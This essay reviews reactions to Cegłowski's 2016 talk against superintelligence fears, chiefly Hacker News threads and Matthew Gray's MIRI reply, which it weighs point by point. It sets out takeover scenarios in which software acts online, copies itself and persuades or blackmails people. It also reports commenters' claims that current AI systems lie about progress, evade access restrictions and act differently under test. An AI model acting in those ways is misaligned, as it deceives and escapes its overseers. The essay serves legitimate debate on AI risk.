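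On Hacker News, the user ctoth argued that closing the leading AI companies would not make the technology disappear, because nobody could unlearn that more computing power produces more capable AI. Another user, mbgerring, replied with a stronger version of Cegłowski's social criticism, arguing that enormous sums were going into AI only because a few very rich people had become captives of an ideology and kept the money flowing by spreading extreme fears about AI. Mbgerring added that none of this was inevitable, that people could easily stop it, and that the money could have gone into clean energy. To show that stopping it would not be easy, ctoth pointed out that the cost of training GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen from $43,000 to $73. A third user objected that GPT-2 was obsolete and that the newest models probably cost billions to train.

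The more damaging reply to mbgerring came from a reader who thought profit and power were enough to explain the spending. If investors would have built the same data centres for the money alone, their beliefs about superintelligence made little difference. Cegłowski's argument about AI cosplay has the same weakness.

A Hacker News user called reducesuffering wrote that events had vindicated the people who worried about superintelligence, and that predictions of AI coming to nothing had "aged incredibly poorly". The user's evidence included the fact that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had become the world's most valuable company. That shows how much money investors expected AI to make. It does not contradict Cegłowski, who had said in Zagreb that machine intelligence would affect the world in profound ways.

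The other piece of evidence was that by 2026 engineers at the leading AI companies were using AI agents to develop and improve their models. This is harder to reconcile with Cegłowski's claim that a trained neural network could not be repeatedly improved, except by retraining it on even more data. The process still differed from his story about the joke-telling robot, which was left unattended for a weekend. One reader noted that each round of improvement was slow and needed a lot of human input, but saw no reason to expect that to last. Another thought that a shortage of computing power would hold back a rapid loop, because a company can carry out only so many training runs at once.

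Some readers thought both camps had missed what mattered. User Animats listed the problems that had arisen: systems that flatter their users, systems that are confidently wrong, and the need for square miles of data centres and far too much training data. "None of that was predicted," Animats wrote. That is too sweeping as a comment on this talk, because Cegłowski had stressed the need for data, though he did not foresee the flattery, the errors or the data centres.

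Another reader thought that even believers in an intelligence explosion had been too conservative, because AI could become superintelligent without improving itself. It needed only "a ridiculous amount of money", which the market had supplied. The same reader said that AI had also proved easier to align with human intentions than people had feared. Others quickly disputed this, one replying that current systems lied about their progress, got around access restrictions and changed their behaviour when they noticed they were being tested.

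User cjcole worried that AI could help unstable people design new infectious agents and order the ingredients, which would not require superintelligence. After reading the talk, cjcole felt mocked as one of the clowns pictured in it and asked whether that was a misreading. It partly was, because Cegłowski defined his target at the start as "Bostrom-style superintelligence" and ended by calling for more attention to how people could use AI to exploit one another. But he also called the belief he was attacking "AI risk" and "AI alarmism", terms that by 2026 covered many worries he had not discussed.

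Several of the talk's harshest critics admired its opening, which laid out six premises behind the case for AI doom. One called the talk a rare critique that understood that case and presented it well, then listed eight of Cegłowski's objections with a short answer to each. Another was impressed by his account of the reasons for caution but then found "just one bad argument after another". Cegłowski meant the talk as a vaccine and wanted his audience to reject the six premises, but these readers found them the most convincing part.

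Readers also disagreed about the comparison with religion. One had often recommended the talk to people discussing artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities as broad as a person's), because they tended to imagine it as the God of the Bible, all-knowing and ready to judge. Another had heard the comparison only from sceptics, and said most people who expected such a machine thought of it as a chess computer that could also do other kinds of thinking.

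### Boing Boing's second post

On 2 June, the day after thoughtpeddler's submission, Boing Boing used the comparison with religion in a headline, *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* The timing suggests that the submission may have prompted the post, but the post doesn't mention Hacker News. It also doesn't mention that the talk was almost ten years old, and because it uses the present tense, a new reader could think Cegłowski was commenting on the AI of 2026.

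Cegłowski had called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" and said that it was completely inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology". Boing Boing left out those last four words, which limited the claim to the technology of 2016. The shortened quotation appears to say that nobody can ever test such fears, at a time when readers on Hacker News were arguing about how AI systems behaved under test.

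The later post also had a different emphasis from Doctorow's. It dropped inequality, the long extract and the comparison with communism, and added Stephen Hawking's cat, the promise of immortality and a warning about letting people who trust long chains of abstract reasoning run a culture. Boing Boing presented this warning as Cegłowski's real worry. It was one of his worries, but he ended the talk with surveillance and the harm that people could do with ordinary machine learning, and neither post mentioned these.

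By 2 June a user called Jach had also submitted Gray's 2017 reply to Hacker News. The post had no comments and only the one point that every post gets automatically.

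## How AI-risk researchers answered

Matthew Gray wrote the fullest known reply to the talk by anyone who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously. He wrote it for MIRI's site eleven weeks after the keynote, and it got one point on Hacker News in 2026. Gray divided Cegłowski's objections into 11 inside-view and 11 outside-view arguments and answered all of them. He thought Cegłowski had laid out Bostrom's case well, apart from some minor errors.

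The inside-view arguments, in Cegłowski's order and under roughly his names, are:

1. Woolly definitions: nobody can define general intelligence, so nobody knows whether a machine could have much more of it than people do.
2. Stephen Hawking's cat: a brilliant mind without physical strength can't make a cat do anything.
3. Einstein's cat: a brilliant mind with physical strength would still have trouble.
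4. Emus: in the 1930s the Australian army went after emus with machine guns, and the emus won.
5. Slavic pessimism: people can't build anything right, so they won't manage to build a safe superintelligence.
6. Complex motivations: a complex mind will probably have complex goals.
7. Actual AI: progress comes from data, and a trained network has no part that anyone could keep improving.
8. My roommate: a very clever mind may want very little.
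9. Brain surgery: nobody can become a great neurosurgeon by operating on their own brain, and an AI may be just as interconnected.
10. Childhood: minds need years of contact with the world and with other people.
11. *Gilligan's Island*: intelligence belongs to civilizations more than to individuals. The castaways in the television comedy had a genius among them and couldn't build a boat.

### What intelligence can do without a body

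In the text on Idle Words, Cegłowski said that Hawking could have spent his whole career studying cat behaviour and still have failed to talk his cat into its carrier. An AI would start out in much the same position, as software on a server that has to talk to people to achieve its goals. If the gap in intelligence were big enough, it might also understand people no better than people understand cats.

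Gray answered that a body matters little in a modern economy. Software with an internet connection can trade shares, make phone calls, hire freelancers, rent computers and copy itself onto them. It could pay someone to move a cat. He also thought cats were a poor stand-in for humanity. People act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so software could persuade, hire or blackmail them using only text.

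Gray makes the stronger case in this exchange, and parts of the talk support him. The late-night radio show that used to frighten Cegłowski reached him only as a voice. Cegłowski also ended by urging his audience not to let the geniuses running their industry talk them into anything, a warning that assumes clever talk can sway people. But Gray's list of things software can do online shows only that an AI could act in the world, not that it could overpower everyone in it, since a freelancer can refuse a job and a bank can freeze an account.

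Gray replied to the emu example that repeated encounters favour the more adaptive side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. Scientists have also developed a gene that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same, until too few females remain to sustain the population. These examples show what knowledge can do, but many people took a long time to accumulate it, which is the point of the *Gilligan's Island* argument.

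Gray replied that a server farm would not resemble a lone genius. It could run an Einstein on every machine, share whatever one learned with all the others, and start from everything humanity has written down. This would make up for a lack of colleagues, but not for a lack of equipment. Cegłowski had said that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to make a microchip. Those designers would have plenty of expertise but no factories or suppliers, which the Einsteins in the server farm would need too. At first they would have to get these from people, so a great deal depends on how well a machine could persuade or pay them.

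### What a machine would want

Cegłowski rejected the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent mind can have a trivial goal. He thought complex minds were likely to have complex motivations, and that this might be part of what being intelligent means. He said a paperclip maximizer would probably spend its time writing poems about paperclips or arguing on a paperclip forum.

In reply, Gray separated the complexity of a plan from the complexity of its goal. A corporation that tries only to maximize its net present value (what its future profits are worth today) has a simple goal but needs an elaborate organization to pursue it. He then imagined a machine that chooses between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory by scoring each plan on the number of paperclips it expects to result. It expects none from the poetry and a million from the factory, so it builds the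 factory. Even a brilliant argument for poetry would not change those scores.

Gray's example is enough to show that a clever machine with a simple goal is possible, which is all the orthogonality thesis claims. But Cegłowski said only that complex motivations were likely, and the example doesn't help settle how likely they are, because it starts with a machine that already cares only about paperclips. It is odd, though, that he expected a machine to write poems, a human hobby, when his premises included a great variety of possible minds. Gray's more useful point was that complex goals need not be humane, so if Cegłowski was right about motivation, the machine would be harder to predict and people would be no safer.

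Cegłowski said the smartest person he ever met was a roommate who played *World of Warcraft* all day. He used the example to argue that an intelligent agent may have no wish to improve itself or conquer anything. But the example also supports the thesis he had just rejected, that a mind's intelligence doesn't determine what it wants.

Gray agreed that people are not maximizers, and took this as a hopeful sign that engineers could design machines for limited tasks. He doubted that companies would do so unprompted, because they can make money from systems that solve more kinds of problem more quickly, and have no such reason to build one that only plays a video game. A company that gave up some capability for safety might also fall behind its competitors. In a footnote, Gray quoted from *The Investigation*, a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem, one of the writers Cegłowski had recommended. One of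 Lem's characters describes two rival powers that hand military strategy to electronic brains. Each brain demands to grow, and neither side dares refuse, because the other might gain a lead. Gray added that this didn't mean Lem would have agreed with him.

His second reason to expect ambitious machines was that maximization is easier to specify than laziness. The standard mathematical agent in game theory, economics and AI chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility, where utility is a number representing how good an outcome is. An instruction to do a reasonable amount and then stop is much harder to write, as Bostrom's example of a machine with only 32 paperclips to make illustrates.

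Gray's commercial argument is the stronger of the two. A company whose AI behaved like the roommate would retrain or replace it. The mathematical argument assumes that somebody writes down the machine's goal, but Cegłowski had pointed out that neural networks are fairly opaque after training. If engineers can't read a network's goals, they have less reason to expect it to maximize a single, well-defined goal, but they also can't be sure its goals are modest.

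### Whether AI can improve itself

Cegłowski's argument from actual AI was the closest to what engineers were doing in 2016. He said the breakthroughs depended more on huge collections of data than on radical advances in algorithms, and that a trained network had no part that engineers could keep adjusting to improve it.

Gray gave this claim one of his shortest replies. He accepted that it might be true, but said that the problem was worth working on even if smarter-than-human machines were a long way off. He added in brackets that the claim might also be false, but didn't explain why.

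He gives his reasons in his reply to the brain surgery argument. A person who discovered a better way to build neurons probably couldn't use it, but a program that discovered a faster way to do the arithmetic in a neural network could install the change, restart, and work better. It could also acquire more hardware, or improve its basic learning algorithm and learn every new subject faster.

Later events favour Gray. By 2026, engineers were using AI agents that could help develop new models without finding anything to adjust in their own networks. An agent can write better training code or plan the next experiment, and the improvement appears in a new network. Cegłowski looked for the self-improvement loop inside the trained network and overlooked the work of training it. The cost of training GPT-2 had also fallen by a factor of almost 600, which is hard to reconcile with his account, since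 more data would have raised the cost.

Still, Cegłowski was right to stress data and scale. If each improvement needs another large and costly training run, a machine can't improve itself many times in a weekend the way the joke-telling robot did.

Gray's answer to the childhood argument also lends some support to Cegłowski's emphasis on data. Gray imagined an old doctor who has seen 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, or 100,000 visits in all. He estimated that Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours, so a machine that learned from one year of its records would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical experience. This answers the claim that people would have to babysit an AI for decades well, at least for skills that can be learned from records, but the machine gets its experience from the medical records of an entire country.

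Elsewhere in the reply, Gray dismissed Cegłowski's complaint about data hunger as unrelated to AI alignment. He was right that a person can fear superintelligence and still insist on collecting data ethically. But Cegłowski was also complaining about people who wanted to build one, and his doctor example shows why they would want the records.

### Building it right

The argument from Slavic pessimism concerned the remedy that Bostrom's readers hoped for, which was to give an AI a "moral fixed point", a set of values that would stay the same through thousands of rounds of self-improvement. Cegłowski compared this to the early twentieth-century attempt to put all of mathematics on a strict logical foundation, which he said had ended in disaster. He also cited Ethereum, a project for writing contracts as software, where somebody had exploited a design flaw to drain tens of millions of dollars.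 Because even code that experts have audited and people have used for years can contain crippling errors, he saw no chance of getting the most complex system ever built right on the first try.

Gray called this a good reason not to attempt it. He thought a sensible plan would not require solving ethics or getting everything right the first time. Researchers could instead give machines limited tasks, design them to have little effect on anything else, and make them corrigible, meaning they would let people correct them or switch them off.

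Cegłowski's premise is sound, but it is hardly a reason not to worry. If programmers can't secure a webcam, nobody should count on them to secure a superintelligence. Their incompetence would be reassuring only if it also kept them from building one, but companies built and sold webcams despite the flaws, which suggests it wouldn't. His pessimism is also a reason to doubt Gray's plan. A machine that reliably stops when asked is also software that someone has to get right, and Gray admitted in his reply about the roommate that researchers still had to work out how to define a limited task.

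Pessimism also strengthens Gray's case for an early start. He argued that people lose little by starting too soon if the danger is easy to avert, but lose a lot by starting too late if it is hard. Cegłowski would have objected that starting early takes attention away from surveillance and other present harms. Gray expected concern about one kind of danger to draw attention to related kinds. Neither offered evidence about how concern about one danger affects attention to others.

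### The dispute over method

Gray answered the outside-view arguments more briefly because he distrusted the whole approach. He thought a good argument should be more likely to work when its conclusion is true. If one clown says 2 + 2 = 4 and another says 2 + 2 = 5, pointing out that the speaker is a clown works equally well against both. Subtracting 2 twice from each side turns the second claim into 0 = 1, which exposes the error, but doesn't refute the first claim.

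Gray put outside-view arguments in the same class as jokes about clowns. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have dismissed him because hardly anyone who says that is right. Anyone who judged the Wright brothers by the record of people who had thought they could fly would have lost money. Gray accepted that missing every such exception is fine when failed experiments do little harm, as with sandcastles. But testing an aeroplane can kill the pilot, and nobody can learn from an experiment that kills everyone, so he thought people had to rely much more on argument when the risk was extinction.

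These examples show that the outside view gets some exceptional cases wrong, but not that it works equally well against true and false claims, because most people who promise to save a billion lives will not do it. Gray conceded that an idea's strangeness should count against it at first, and that anyone who thinks they live at a pivotal time should start out doubtful. But he held that once he had heard a person's arguments, it hardly mattered whether the person had looked like a crank. This answers Cegłowski's point about the robes and the remote compound in his UFO story. It does not answer the long record of failed predictions that the world is about to be transformed, which is a reason for doubt no matter who is speaking.

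How much doubt is reasonable depends on that record. If one such prediction in a thousand comes true, the odds start at 1 to 999. A convincing argument that triples the odds raises them only to 3 to 999, a probability of about 0.3 per cent. A listener would need evidence hundreds of times stronger to think the prediction as likely as not. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only illustrative, and the answer depends on the comparison chosen, since superintelligence looks far less plausible when grouped with religious prophecies than with dangerous technologies.

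On similar grounds, one defender recommended the talk to people worried about AI risk. The defender read Cegłowski as saying that such a strange idea needs far more evidence than anyone had supplied before people rearrange their lives around it. On this reading, he was not really trying to refute Bostrom. A feeling that something sounds crazy has a decent record as a first filter, though mockery is poor evidence that a particular claim is false. The defender thought Cegłowski's comparison with alchemy showed that he was actually agnostic.

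Critics of this defence replied that being agnostic doesn't excuse anyone from deciding what to do. A person playing Russian roulette doesn't know where the bullet is, and has every reason to find out. The Los Alamos physicists didn't know whether the atmosphere would burn, so they did the calculation. Another reader accepted that the idea resembled some disreputable ones, but said this should lower the odds of its being true only once, not again with each new resemblance. The complaint is fair, because several of the talk's 11 outside-view arguments are different ways of saying that the belief looks like a religion.

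The defender's agnosticism is more reasonable than the talk itself, in which Cegłowski called the arguments for superintelligence "somewhat silly" and the belief "a crazy idea". It makes sense to demand strong evidence before giving up a career over an argument one has just heard, but much less sense to demand it before anyone studies the problem.

Gray also replied to Cegłowski's charge of crankishness by naming ten people whose views made the concern look respectable, including Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. This was a reasonable reply, but Khatchadourian had found many prominent researchers who disagreed with Bostrom, so a count of experts did not clearly favour either side.

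He also classed the comparison with alchemy as an outside-view argument, although it is a claim about how little anyone understands the mind. He answered that some of the mysteries may not matter, because a machine might solve problems flexibly without being conscious, and without its makers knowing what consciousness is. The AI agents of 2026 support the last point, since companies built them without settling what consciousness is.

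### Gray's five cruxes

Gray ended with a list of "cruxes", beliefs that mattered so much to his position that giving up any one of them would make him much more sympathetic to Cegłowski:

1. An agent can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent.
2. Other things being equal, more computing ability brings more power.
3. A machine can use computing ability to improve itself, in a loop that doubles its ability in a time closer to weeks than to years.
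4. There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that come close to maximizing whatever objective people assign them.
5. Empathy and restraint depend partly on special features of the human brain, so it would be easier to build a general problem solver without them.

Cegłowski would probably have accepted the first crux. He denied that an intelligent machine would have simple goals, but he never claimed it would be kind, and he spent much of the talk on powerful people whose benevolence he doubted. His arguments about cats and emus challenge the second crux, and his argument about the roommate challenges the fourth. He said little about the fifth, although he mentioned that emotions seem to have a profound effect on how people think. If a mind can't reason well without something like emotion, the fifth might be false.

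The third is the most open to challenge. The use of AI agents in AI research is evidence for a loop, but not for how fast it would run. Gray may also have given speed too much importance, because a loop that took years could still produce a dangerous machine. The main difference is that people would have more time to notice and respond.

All five are claims about minds, machines and markets. Learning more about the character of people who believe in superintelligence would not have changed Gray's mind, whereas Cegłowski thought their character was a reason to hesitate even for someone persuaded by the arguments. Gray said they would need a longer exchange to produce a list they both accepted, but there is no sign that they had one.

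### Later answers

The entrepreneur Liron Shapira responded to the talk on his podcast *Doom Debates* in August 2024. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky is known to have responded to it.

The argument over method continued without Cegłowski. Gray had agreed with him that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". As a partial remedy, Gray offered Yudkowsky's advice that researchers imagine having unlimited computing power, so that they could state an idea simply enough for a colleague to see on a whiteboard that it was wrong. This helps to catch mistakes in reasoning, but an idea can pass this test and still be false of real machines.

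Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay on the website of their company, Mechanize. They were replying to critics who said the company's work would destroy the world. They also complained that no single text united the AI safety community, so they had no standard argument to answer. Cegłowski had an easier task in 2016 because he could treat Bostrom's book as the standard text. After someone reposted the Mechanize essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected to the idea that only empirical evidence should count, and said Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument years before.

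The demand for evidence was more reasonable in 2025 than in 2016, because researchers now had capable systems to test. They can check whether a model deceives people or resists correction, but they can't test whether a much more powerful one would kill everyone, so they still have to argue about how far the results apply to such a model.

Cegłowski is not known to have replied to Gray or made any later statement about superintelligence. According to the encyclopedia article *Maciej Cegłowski*, he did return to his blog in 2023 to argue against another grand technological plan, landing people on Mars.
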